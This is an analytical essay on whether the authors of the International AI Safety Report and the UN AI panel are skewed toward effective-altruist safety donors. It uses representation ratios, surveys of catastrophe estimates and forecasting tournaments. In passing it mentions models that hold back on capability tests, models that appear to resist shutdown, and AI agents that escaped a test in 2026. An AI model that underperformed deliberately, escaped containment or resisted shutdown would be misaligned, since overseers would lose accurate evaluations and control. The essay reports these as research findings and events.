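The row on specialised organisations is the fairest comparison. The broad figures for the senior advisers and the UN members are based on much less information, because few of their biographies mention research grants. Apart from Bengio's, the ties to donors that Byline Times reported would have to come from research grants, fellowships or past jobs, since the other members' listed employers are not safety organisations.

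The charge that donors filled the assessments with their grantees therefore fits the Safety Report better than the UN Panel, but only partly, because most of the Safety Report's writers work at universities and the confirmed grants reach only a few of them. Concerns about company influence apply more to the UN Panel, where a Microsoft or Meta employee is an author, while those companies can only comment on a draft of the Safety Report.

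### Who drafted the UN text

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI does not say in its preliminary report which members wrote each of the seven domain sections. It names the three United Nations University editors as Jiaee Cheong, Kevin Kohler and Max Springer. It also lists nine rapporteurs from UN bodies, including three from UNESCO and two from the human rights office, but does not explain what they did.

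The make-up of the whole Panel may be a poor guide to who shaped each part of the text. Forty people are too many to draft together, so a few members or staff must have written each passage for the others to correct. If two or three specialists wrote the pages on control of AI agents, the other members influenced those pages mainly by deciding whether to object. With about three months for the whole report, they may have had little time to challenge work outside their own fields. A note of who led each section would help readers check whose views shaped it.

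The preliminary report also names no outside reviewers. The Panel calls it a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests most of this consultation was still to come. The Safety Report is stronger on outside review. Its writers have more ties to safety donors than the UN's authors do, but many people with other backgrounds read the text before it came out.

### People who work on both

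Bengio and two of the senior advisers, Ludermir and Schölkopf, are also on the UN Panel, but none of the 33 writers is. A fourth UN Panel member, Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, was India's nominee to advise Bengio in July 2025.

The staff overlap too. Amandeep Gill, the UN under-secretary-general who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, was at that time also the UN's nominee to the Safety Report. Five people from Mila work in the Safety Report's secretariat, and Mila says it is involved in the UN initiative "at various levels". The UN secretariat does not direct the Panel's scientific work, and Gill, like the other nominees, could only comment on the Safety Report.

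Four of the UN Panel's 40 members also had a role in the Safety Report, three of them only as advisers. This modest overlap gives the panel experience with this kind of assessment. It could explain why the two texts agree on a risk only if those four had unusual influence over the other 36, which is at least plausible for Bengio.

### The sceptics

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI, and are well-known sceptics of arguments about existential risk. Both contributed to the 2025 edition of the Safety Report and returned for the next one, Kapoor in the writing group and Narayanan as a senior adviser. Inviting them twice suggests that the panel was not trying to keep sceptics out.

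In an interview with Princeton University, Kapoor said that the 2025 edition was valuable because it showed a consensus on risks among experts with "wildly different opinions". He also thought it useful to set out where they disagree, because those areas often need the most research.

Kapoor's part in that edition shows that a sceptic could influence the text. In his section on open models, which developers let others download and run, he argued for focusing on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people can already do with existing technology. He gave the example of a 2023 class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that seemed to show how a language model could help someone make a biological weapon, and said that all the information involved was also on Wikipedia. By this standard, alarm would still be justified if models started to add more danger, and in 2025 several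 companies put extra safeguards on new models because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

Still, the presence of two sceptics does not show how the other writers weighed the evidence. Kapoor is one of 33 writers, and Narayanan only comments. Contributors probably think the report is worth doing, so they are likely to have a better opinion of it than sceptics who stayed away or were not asked. Timnit Gebru, one of the harshest critics of effective altruism's role in AI safety, is not listed as a contributor to the 2026 edition.

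Deborah Raji, who helped write the interim report, is also missing in 2026. The narrower scope, which left out bias and privacy, may explain her absence, or she may have been busy. Paul Christiano, a senior adviser to the interim report whose links to effective altruism alarmed some staff at NIST, is missing too, so the people who left did not all come from one side.

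## The reply that the expertise is concentrated in this community

Ten of the 33 people who wrote the 2026 Safety Report work at organisations that specialise in AI safety, forecasting or long-term risk. Defenders see nothing suspicious in this, because few people study how an AI system might escape human control, how it could help someone make a biological weapon, or how to test it for dangerous abilities. A handful of donors pay for much of this work, so a panel that excluded everyone with ties to them would have to judge the research without most of the people who know how to do it.

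The relevant knowledge is quite specific. Suppose a company reports that its new model scored low on a test of whether it could help a novice make a pathogen. A specialist would ask whether the testers gave the model the right tools, how hard they tried to get its best performance, and whether it recognized the test and held back. Someone new to the subject might find the low score reassuring. Inexperience can also cause false alarms. When a model appears to resist shutdown in an experiment, a specialist will check whether the experimenters had more or less instructed it to.

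General expertise in AI does not guarantee this knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey of 111 AI experts, found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. The least worried experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Ignorance may make people complacent, but people who find the risk far-fetched also have little reason to read about it. And 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so a panel of general AI experts would probably not have ignored the subject.

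The obvious alternative source of specialists is the AI companies. Pouget and colleagues noted that much of the latest data on what advanced models can do is proprietary. But a company employee has a more direct stake in the findings than a researcher whose institute once had a grant from Coefficient Giving. A panel that avoided both groups would have very few specialists left. Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That is probably an underestimate, but the field is still small. By a rough estimate, organisations dedicated to AI safety and its governance had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025.

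This is a good argument for having some specialists on the writing team, but it does not show how many there should be. Three or four might be enough to explain how capability tests work, and knowing that does not make someone a good judge of how likely a catastrophe is.

### The over-representation ratio

One way to judge whether ten is too many is to divide the share of the panel with ties by the share of the reference pool with ties:

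ratio = (tied members ÷ all panel members) ÷ (tied people ÷ all people in the pool)

A ratio of 1 means that people with ties are as common on the panel as among the people who could have served on it, and a ratio of 3 means that they are three times as common.

Ten of 33, or 30%, is a reasonable working figure for the Safety Report's panel. Those ten people work for the same type of employer, and not all have a confirmed tie to a donor. But the number falls between the eight writers with confirmed ties on the broad count and the 13 who may have them. The pool shares in this table are illustrative.

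| Share of the pool with ties | Writers with ties expected among 33 | Ratio if the panel has ten |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Fewer than 1 | About 15 |
| 10% | 3 | About 3 |
| 30% | 10 | About 1 |
| 40% | 13 | About 0.8 |

The same ten people look like the result of a rigged selection in the top row and slightly under-represented in the bottom row. The panel is the same in both rows, so most of the dispute is about which pool of experts to compare it with.

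The 2% is easy to confuse with a real figure of 2% that measures something else. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks scientific literature, estimated that safety made up 2% of all AI research. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* counted about 30,000 safety articles between 2017 and 2022. A critic who used this 2% to get a ratio of 15 would have to assume that everyone who wrote a safety article has a tie, and that any AI researcher could have written the Safety Report. Both assumptions are clearly false. The first makes the ratio too low and the second makes it too high, and there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel.

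### From 30,000 papers to 28

There is no agreed list of AI safety researchers. Georgetown's ETO says there is no widely accepted standard for what counts as safety research, so it wrote its own definition. According to Semafor, the Georgetown researchers chose a broad one that goes beyond existential risk to include work on algorithmic fairness, gender bias and attacks that corrupt training data. By this definition, the pool of researchers is large and international. ETO reports that between 2019 and 2024, authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 English-language articles, 21% of the world total, and authors at Chinese organisations contributed to 6,772, or 12%.

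ETO belongs to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a major Open Philanthropy grantee, so even this measure of the pool comes from an institution with a tie. But its broad definition of the pool doesn't favour the donors, because it includes more people without ties and so makes the panel look more skewed.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also argued for a broad view of the field. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined AI terms with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers found through 11 influential works, for a total of 383 papers. The most common concern was noisy or unusual data, which can cause a system to misclassify its inputs. The few papers that directly discussed existential risk fell into the smallest of eight categories. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that treating AI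 safety as mainly about existential risk could exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons. Kasirzadeh is one of the 33 Safety Report writers, so at least one of them has publicly argued for this broader view.

A defender could answer that a search for "robust" was bound to find a lot of ordinary engineering. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on catastrophic risk first appears. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these limits. Their review shows that many people do safety research of some kind, but not that an expert on noisy images could assess a test for deceptive behaviour.

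A narrower definition of safety gives very different results. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) defined it as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. There were 2,182 safety papers over the whole period, and the yearly count rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Nearly three-quarters dealt with how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them to behave. Only 28 were mainly about control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological risk.

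The count of 28 is approximate. The method gave each paper a single main topic, so a paper about attacking a model to extract weapons advice would probably have counted as an attack paper. A human reviewer also agreed with the original labels in only 73% of the cases where two language models had disagreed. Even if the true number were five times higher, it would be a small part of the field.

Defenders can say that this result confirms how scarce the relevant specialists are. Critics can reply that the field's most alarming topics have hardly been through peer review at the main conferences, and that self-described experts on them have mostly been judged by each other. Much of the work missing from those conferences is in company reports, preprints and forum posts, which fewer outsiders have checked.

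### What the measured shares suggest

These counts don't cover who paid for the research, but acknowledgements and affiliations give a rough idea. The full text is available for about 2,300 safety papers accepted between 2019 and mid-2026 by three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. About 600 of them, or 26%, have a confirmed link to a known safety organisation, safety programme, AI company or funder. Using 26% as the pool share gives a ratio of about 1.2 for the Safety Report. This ratio is probably too low, because the 600 papers include some from companies such as Google DeepMind, and the writing team has no company employees.

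A fairer comparison uses the narrow count of ties, which includes only employers with grants from the three main donors or from funds they support. Three of the 33 writers, or 9%, have such ties. Of the conference papers, 120 credit Open Philanthropy and eight credit the Future of Life Institute, together less than 6% of the total. The writers' share is about 1.6 times as high, but that difference could easily be due to chance. If 6% of the pool had such ties, a random draw of 33 people would include three or more of them about three times in ten.

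These figures count papers rather than people. They can overstate the pool's share of ties when one author's grant puts a donor's name on a paper with ten authors, and understate it when authors don't mention a general grant to their employer. To measure the share properly, researchers would need to list qualified people, look up their employers and grants in the same way as for the panel, and compare the results with the panel's. Nobody appears to have done this. The existing figures make a ratio of 15 very hard to believe, but they can't show whether the panel matches its pool or has two or three times as many ties.

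### Whether the pool includes AI ethics

The ratio also depends on whether the pool includes researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and surveillance. Few of them have been close to the donors in this dispute. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) found 2,874 papers purely on safety and 2,959 purely on ethics at 12 conferences, which suggests the two fields are about the same size there. If 40% of safety researchers had ties and no ethics researchers did, combining the fields would halve the share of the pool with ties to 20%. The ratio for ten writers in 33 would then rise from about 0.8 to 1.5.

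Safety and ethics researchers seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller built a network of 4,564 authors with at least two papers each and reported that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. If pure safety and pure ethics researchers had chosen co-authors at random, about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one field. Roytburg and Miller also shuffled the authors' field labels and confirmed that the separation was unlikely to be due to chance.

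However, the headline figure of 83.1% makes the fields look more separate than they are. Of the authors in the network, 51% had worked on both subjects. The percentages for each field (73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics) combine to give exactly 83.1% if collaborations with these authors are left out, which suggests that the calculation excluded them. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields, but the figure was still 53% with shuffled labels, so most of that concentration is normal for a network of this shape.

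A chair who wanted people able to judge both kinds of risk could have considered the more than 2,000 researchers whom the study counted as publishing on both. It identified them by keywords, so some may know one of the subjects only slightly.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, studied the content of papers instead of their authorship. They had a language model score 3,555 papers and checked its scores on a sample. The model placed 95.4% in a category they call disengagement, and 60% of safety papers and 75% of ethics papers never referred to the other field. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their method also counts papers in which the subject never came up. A paper on stabilizing a robot's controls, for example, has no particular reason to discuss surveillance. The safety half of the collection is also a poor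 reference pool for a panel because it came partly from a list of 35 prominent laboratories and researchers, and a pool built from a community's best-known members tends to make a panel from that community look normal.

These divisions could skew a panel even if the chair didn't want to favour anyone. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites an ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, which found that the AI safety community was close-knit and relied heavily on trust and reputation. People in such a community who need a writer quickly will probably ask colleagues, who will mostly suggest people they know. When Bengio became chair of the Safety Report, its first deadline was about six months away.

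### The right pool depends on the question

Governments at Bletchley asked for a report on the most capable AI systems. That gave specialists in those systems a stronger claim to be on the writing team than a report on AI in general would have, since experts on facial recognition or credit scoring would have been just as relevant to a general report. But even the narrower 2026 edition covers jobs, fake content and human autonomy as well as biological weapons and loss of control. Labour economists are the obvious people to write the pages on jobs, and very few of them depend on AI safety donors.

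The most useful comparison is therefore between subjects, which a single ratio for all 33 writers can't show. If the ten specialists mostly wrote about loss of control and dangerous capabilities, their number is easy to defend, but the shortage of expertise would not explain their also writing most of the pages on other subjects. A record of who drafted each section would settle this with less work than another study of the literature.

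The UN Panel has a much broader remit, so its pool should include doctors, teachers, lawyers and many others. Only one of its 40 members, Bengio, works at a specialised safety organisation. A ratio based on one person is almost meaningless, since replacing him would reduce it to zero. The Panel hardly has too many safety specialists, and a defender might worry that it has too few to check the passages on control of AI agents.

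Even on loss of control, safety specialists are the right people to explain how an experiment worked, but they have a weaker claim to decide by themselves whether the whole line of research rests on a sound premise. Astrologers know more about astrology than astronomers do, but that doesn't qualify them to decide alone whether it works. AI safety has much better evidence than astrology. Its researchers run experiments that can prove them wrong, and in the summer of 2026 AI agents broke out of a test, as some researchers had long feared. But escaping a test is far from causing a catastrophe, and judging how far also requires people whose careers don't depend on the answer.

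### Did the donors create the shortage?

Critics can reply, with good reason, that the donors paid to train many of the specialists, so the pool of experts itself reflects the donors' influence. Loi and colleagues complain that the approach to AI associated with effective altruism receives "outsized resources". If the critics are right, even a ratio of 0.8 would not be reassuring.

Newcomers can easily end up with ties. *Math for AI safety* (2026), which invites mathematicians to work on the subject, lists four sources of funding: Coefficient Giving, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the UK AI Security Institute. Only the last is a government body. A mathematician with no opinion about AI catastrophe who followed this advice could have a tie to Coefficient Giving or Tallinn within a year.

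The rejoinder explains the shortage of experts but doesn't relieve it. A country whose only volcanologists had trained at a mining company's institute would still need their advice during an eruption, though it would be wise to start training others. Similarly, the shortage of AI risk experts is a reason to use the present specialists and to fund new ones from other sources. With each edition of an assessment, it becomes a weaker excuse for relying on the same specialists.

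The shortage of experts outside this community appears to be easing. Known safety organisations or funders were behind five of the nine safety papers at the three machine learning conferences in 2019, and 150 of the 954 (16%) available so far for 2026. The community published far more than before, but the number of papers from outside it grew faster. Most of the outside researchers probably work on how models behave and not on biological weapons or loss of control, so they could not replace every specialist on the panel. But their work makes it harder to argue that a chair cannot find experts outside the community.

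Defenders also point out that every specialised field has patrons. The acknowledgements of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) show how mixed the funding can be. One contributor, Christian Schroeder de Witt, received support from British public research funds, a Swiss defence agency, OpenAI, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Schmidt Futures. Another, The Anh Han, received funding from a British research council and the Future of Life Institute. It is hard to infer from the label "tied" whom either of them would be afraid to offend.

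The comparison with other fields is less reassuring than defenders suggest. Drug companies pay for many trials of their own drugs, and the problems this caused led to rules requiring researchers to register trials and disclose who paid for them. AI safety philanthropy is also unusually concentrated. Open Philanthropy is credited in 120 of the conference papers, and no other philanthropic funder is credited in more than ten. Relying on a patron is normal, but it is riskier when the patron has a firm view about the question.

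Other patrons can assemble safety experts. In late 2024, Mozilla staff helped organise the Columbia Convening, a meeting on openness and AI safety. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) lists 28 participants, including people from Meta, NVIDIA and the Linux Foundation, the critic Abeba Birhane, and David Krueger of Mila. At least three participants, Guillaume Avrin, Rishi Bommasani and Dawn Song, also contributed to the 2025 Safety Report. A panel drawn from this meeting would have had fewer obvious links to effective altruist donors. It would also have included several people whose employers benefit from open software, and critics would have had good reason to question that.

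### What outsiders could add

Specialists in AI safety mostly study models, not the people and institutions that use them. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, while about 1% used data from human participants and fewer than 1% examined deployed systems. Whether a dangerous ability leads to a disaster depends on much more than the model, and other professions know more about those other factors.

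Security engineers know how real attackers choose targets and how quickly defenders recover. Public health experts can say which steps in making a pathogen require practical laboratory skill, and whether hospitals would detect an outbreak in time. Economists can estimate how fast firms adopt a new technology, which affects how soon any harm would become widespread. Lawyers can explain which existing rules already apply when an AI agent causes damage. Any of this knowledge could make an assessment more or less alarming. For example, a security engineer might find that a feared attack would fail against ordinary defences, or that most hospitals don't have those defences.

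The Safety Report already gets some of this advice, mainly from people who comment on drafts. Bengio and colleagues thank 71 informal reviewers, including the labour economist David Autor and Sander van der Linden, a psychologist who studies misinformation. Moving one or two such people onto the writing team would give them real influence without removing any specialist.

Experts from outside this community also have interests. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), three contributors disclose that they work for Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for developers and governments, and that several of the recommendations could expand the market for the company's services. One of them, Dan Lahav, was also an informal reviewer of the 2026 Safety Report. A security expert with no tie to effective altruism may therefore have a more direct financial interest in warnings about AI than a professor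 with a grant from Coefficient Giving.

Outsiders would need help with some questions. A virologist can judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, but not whether the model gave worse instructions because it recognised the test. Economists can estimate what a failure of control would cost, but they have no special expertise in how likely an AI agent is to cause one. The panel would still need people who have spent years testing these systems, and for now many of them have worked on grants from the same few donors.

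## Whether a panel's make-up changes its judgement

Putting more safety specialists on a panel changes its report only if they judge the evidence differently from the people they replace. Nobody appears to have tested this directly by having two panels, one with ties to safety donors and one without, write the same assessment. Surveys and forecasting studies come closest. They show that groups differ widely in how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, but provide much less evidence about why.

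### What surveys of each group show

The best-known figure for AI researchers in general comes from a survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In October 2023 it emailed about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, and offered them $50 to take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies. To keep the survey short, AI Impacts put most questions to only some respondents, and it asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Half gave 5% or more, and a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%.

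People who work on the risk give higher figures. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential-risk and AI safety work asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published. Their answers ranged from 5%, the same as the typical AI researcher's estimate, to 95%.

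The safety leaders' median is five times as high, but the questions were different. The summit's question covered catastrophe from any cause, including nuclear war, by a set date, while AI Impacts asked only about AI and set no date. The deadline probably matters little, because AI Impacts asked another 655 people about the next 100 years and the median was still 5%.

Small changes in wording can matter more. When AI Impacts asked a further 661 people about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, their median answer was 10%. This narrower question got the higher answer, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction and so cannot be more likely than all of them together. AI also improved a great deal in the two years between the surveys, and some researchers may have become more worried.

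Self-selection is a bigger problem. People who go to a summit on existential risk mostly already think the risk deserves their time, as the summit's organisers acknowledged. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an even more worried group, the audience at a Harvard University event. Before the event, their median answer to a version of the AI Impacts question was about 50%, twice the figure for the summit's leaders. A high estimate therefore need not come from expertise or a donor's money.

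The AI Impacts sample was much broader, but only 15% of the people contacted replied. Grace and colleagues tried to limit self-selection by describing the survey vaguely in their emails. Only about one respondent in ten had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. Thinking about the risk may raise people's estimates, or worried people may think about it more. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the same problem arises with grants.

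The general researchers and the panels also overlap slightly. Bengio and Balaraman Ravindran, who now sit on the UN Panel, are among the respondents who agreed to be named.

### Objections to the AI Impacts survey

Open Philanthropy and other effective altruist funders have paid for some of AI Impacts' work, and critics suspect that their outlook shaped the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported several complaints, including one from Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the survey and declined to take part. He objected that it was written from an "AI-doomer" perspective and required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build machines better than humans at every task.

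Some questions did include that assumption, but the one behind the 5% headline did not. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, and this complaint is harder to answer because the survey did not ask them to justify their numbers.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it. He said the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism, and that such talk distracts from more urgent problems. But the survey also asked about 11 other worrying scenarios, and asking about extinction evidently did not stop researchers from worrying about other harms. Of those who answered, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same of worsening economic inequality.

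Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that senior people were too busy to reply. The response rates support her suspicion, since researchers with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted. People in industry were even less likely to respond. Grace and colleagues found no sign that these gaps had much effect on the results, but they could not find out what the people who didn't respond thought.

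Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts, told Scientific American that it was important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. Responding to the charge that she and her colleagues were effective altruists, she said she could perhaps "denounce EA or something". She added that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' views varied more than people assumed. She addresses motives better than the effect of the questions. The ties are easy to find, since the paper thanks Jaan Tallinn, Max Tegmark and Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving for their help.

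The most serious problem may be using percentages at all. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. When the researchers first showed them the odds of some very unlikely events, the median estimate fell from 5% to about one in 15 million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and should be harder to sway, but nobody knows how much harder.

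If the critics are right that the survey exaggerated researchers' worries, general AI researchers are further from the safety community than the 5% and 25% figures indicate. A panel's make-up would then matter more, so the objections to the survey are no reason to worry less about a tilt.

### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to get people with different views to argue. About half of the 169 participants were experts on nuclear war, pandemics, AI and other threats. The rest were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political and economic questions about the next year or two. From June to October the participants made forecasts, wrote out their reasons and revised both after discussing them in teams.

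Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to pay a prize, so for distant events the organisers rewarded people who correctly predicted what the other participants would say. They also gave prizes for good explanations.

According to a summary of the results on the EA Forum, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, counting a population below 5,000 as extinction. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, about an eighth as much. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the figures were 12% and 2.13%. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the summary, later helped write the 2026 Safety Report.

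About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended an effective altruist meetup, according to a passage that readers quote under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. This could explain part of the gap between their forecasts, but the 42% covers experts on every threat, and only about 30 people made the expert forecasts on AI. The AI experts' 3% estimate was also slightly below the 5% from AI Impacts' much broader sample. The comparison is rough because the tournament defined extinction more narrowly, but it does not fit the idea that contact with the movement always goes with high estimates.

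Another possibility is that worried people become experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) argues that people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes are more likely to study them, and may then work for years without feedback that would correct the mistake. It finds no similar reason for overly optimistic people to do well in forecasting contests, and concludes that the experts are probably wrong, rather than the forecasters. As support, it notes that people who were worried about AI also tended to give higher estimates for apparently unrelated threats.

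One weakness of the argument is that forecasting contests could favour optimists. Most dramatic events do not happen within a year or two, so a person who habitually bets against them will build up a good record, but that habit would be a poor guide to a technology that changes quickly.

About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed to the end may also have been unusual. Among those who remained, the people who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that those most worried about AI overestimated how worried the others were, and made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views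 when they are unlikely to face an embarrassing correction.

Four months of discussion changed few minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. The two groups disagreed about the probability by a factor of eight, but both gave the largest share to AI when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the various threats. Their similar priorities may matter more to a panel than their disagreement about the probability.

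### Why discussion did not close the gap

To study the disagreement more closely, the institute then brought together 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, in April and May 2023. It asked them to estimate the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the concerned group's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

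Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff and other effective altruists suggested the members of the concerned group. The gap was large because the organisers looked for people who disagreed. The study therefore cannot show how common either opinion is among experts, but it can help explain why such a gap exists.

Ignorance of the other side's arguments does not seem to explain the disagreement. According to the EA Forum summary, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned member 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also expected powerful AI (systems better than humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work) by 2100, with the sceptics putting the chance at 90% and the concerned group at 88%.

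They disagreed mainly about what would happen next. The concerned group thought that by 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics' median date was 2450. The groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30% respectively, that AI would cause at least one of several very bad outcomes within the next thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being.

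The sceptics and the concerned members differed in their general outlook, not only in their views on AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned members started from the many animal species that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned members were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems.

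Each group looked for events before 2030 that would change its mind. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar tester that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even this would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face was roughly the kind of evidence the sceptics had asked for, although it involved escaping from a test rather than resisting shutdown.

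Members of both groups also said they would be strongly influenced by whether their peers changed their minds. They may trust them to notice important evidence. But if a panel's members mostly share the same peers, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it independently.

### How the forecasts have fared

By the autumn of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

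That favours the experts, but only on the speed of progress. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and they were about equally accurate over all the resolved questions. Accuracy so far has shown no relationship with beliefs about catastrophe by 2100, so these results are almost no help in deciding whether to trust the 3% or the 0.38%.

A later project by the institute included many more professions. Since June 2025 it has regularly surveyed over 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. *Introducing LEAP* lists 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The policy specialists include staff of Epoch AI and GovAI, which also employ writers of the Safety Report, and staff of AI Now, which is better known for criticising the industry.

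These professional groups differed little in their forecasts. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when about 20 would be expected by chance if the groups held the same views. Individual experts still disagreed widely. The similarity between groups is the best evidence that replacing a computer scientist with an economist would not change a panel's forecasts much. However, the questions were about AI's progress and adoption, and people who agree on those can disagree about catastrophe, as the 22 participants in the 2023 study did.

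One result from the new panel also shows how easy it is to misdescribe such figures. The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to very rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked them what share of the panel would say in 2030 that rapid progress best described the world. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed this out.

Experts and superforecasters have since moved closer together. In 2025 and in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The gap between them halved in nine months. Superforecasters' median forecast for human-level AI is now 2047, slightly sooner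 than the experts' 2050.

Nine months of AI progress thus did more to bring the two groups together than four months of argument had in 2022. The forecasts may still be too cautious. In the same survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human about 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

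### What averaging would do

Suppose a panel reports the average of its members' estimates, and that some members think like the summit's leaders (25%) and the others like the typical AI researcher (5%). If three in ten are of the first kind, the result is:

0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 5% = 7.5% + 3.5% = 11%

The proportion is close to the Safety Report's, where ten of the 33 writers work at specialised organisations. The panel's figure would be more than double that of a panel of typical AI researchers, but it would fall if the panel used the median instead.

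| Members at 25%, with the rest at 5% | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 10 | 7% | 5% |
| 3 in 10 | 11% | 5% |
| 6 in 10 | 17% | 25% |

Each extra member at 25% raises the panel's mean slightly, but these members don't affect the median until they are a majority, when they determine it. The mean is also sensitive to extreme opinions, which some well-known researchers hold. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* gives the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99% and Yann LeCun's as effectively zero. One member at 99% would raise the mean of a 33-person panel from 5% to nearly 8% and leave the median unchanged.

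Whether an average of 11% shows a tilt depends on the views of all qualified people. If three in ten of them, as on the panel, put the chance at 25% and the rest put it at 5%, a fairly chosen panel would also average 11%, and there would be no tilt. If only one in ten put it at 25%, a fair panel would average 7%, and the tilt would be four percentage points.

The example assumes that members keep their opinions when they meet, which the tournament makes plausible. It also assumes, with less support, that the ten specialists on the Safety Report think like the people at the summit. Nobody appears to have published the writers' own estimates. Sam Manning, the specialist on jobs, may have no strong opinion about extinction, and some of the professors on the team may be more worried than any of the specialists.

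### When a panel publishes no probability

The two international assessments publish text rather than an average of their members' estimates of the probability of extinction. A writer who puts that probability at 25% and one who puts it at 5% can both sign a sentence saying that experts disagree about the likelihood and that the outcome would be very severe. Readers would then not see how far apart the two estimates are. The two writers might also give the subject similar space, since both sides in the tournament ranked AI first for extra funding and some sceptics in the 2023 study called a 1% risk high.

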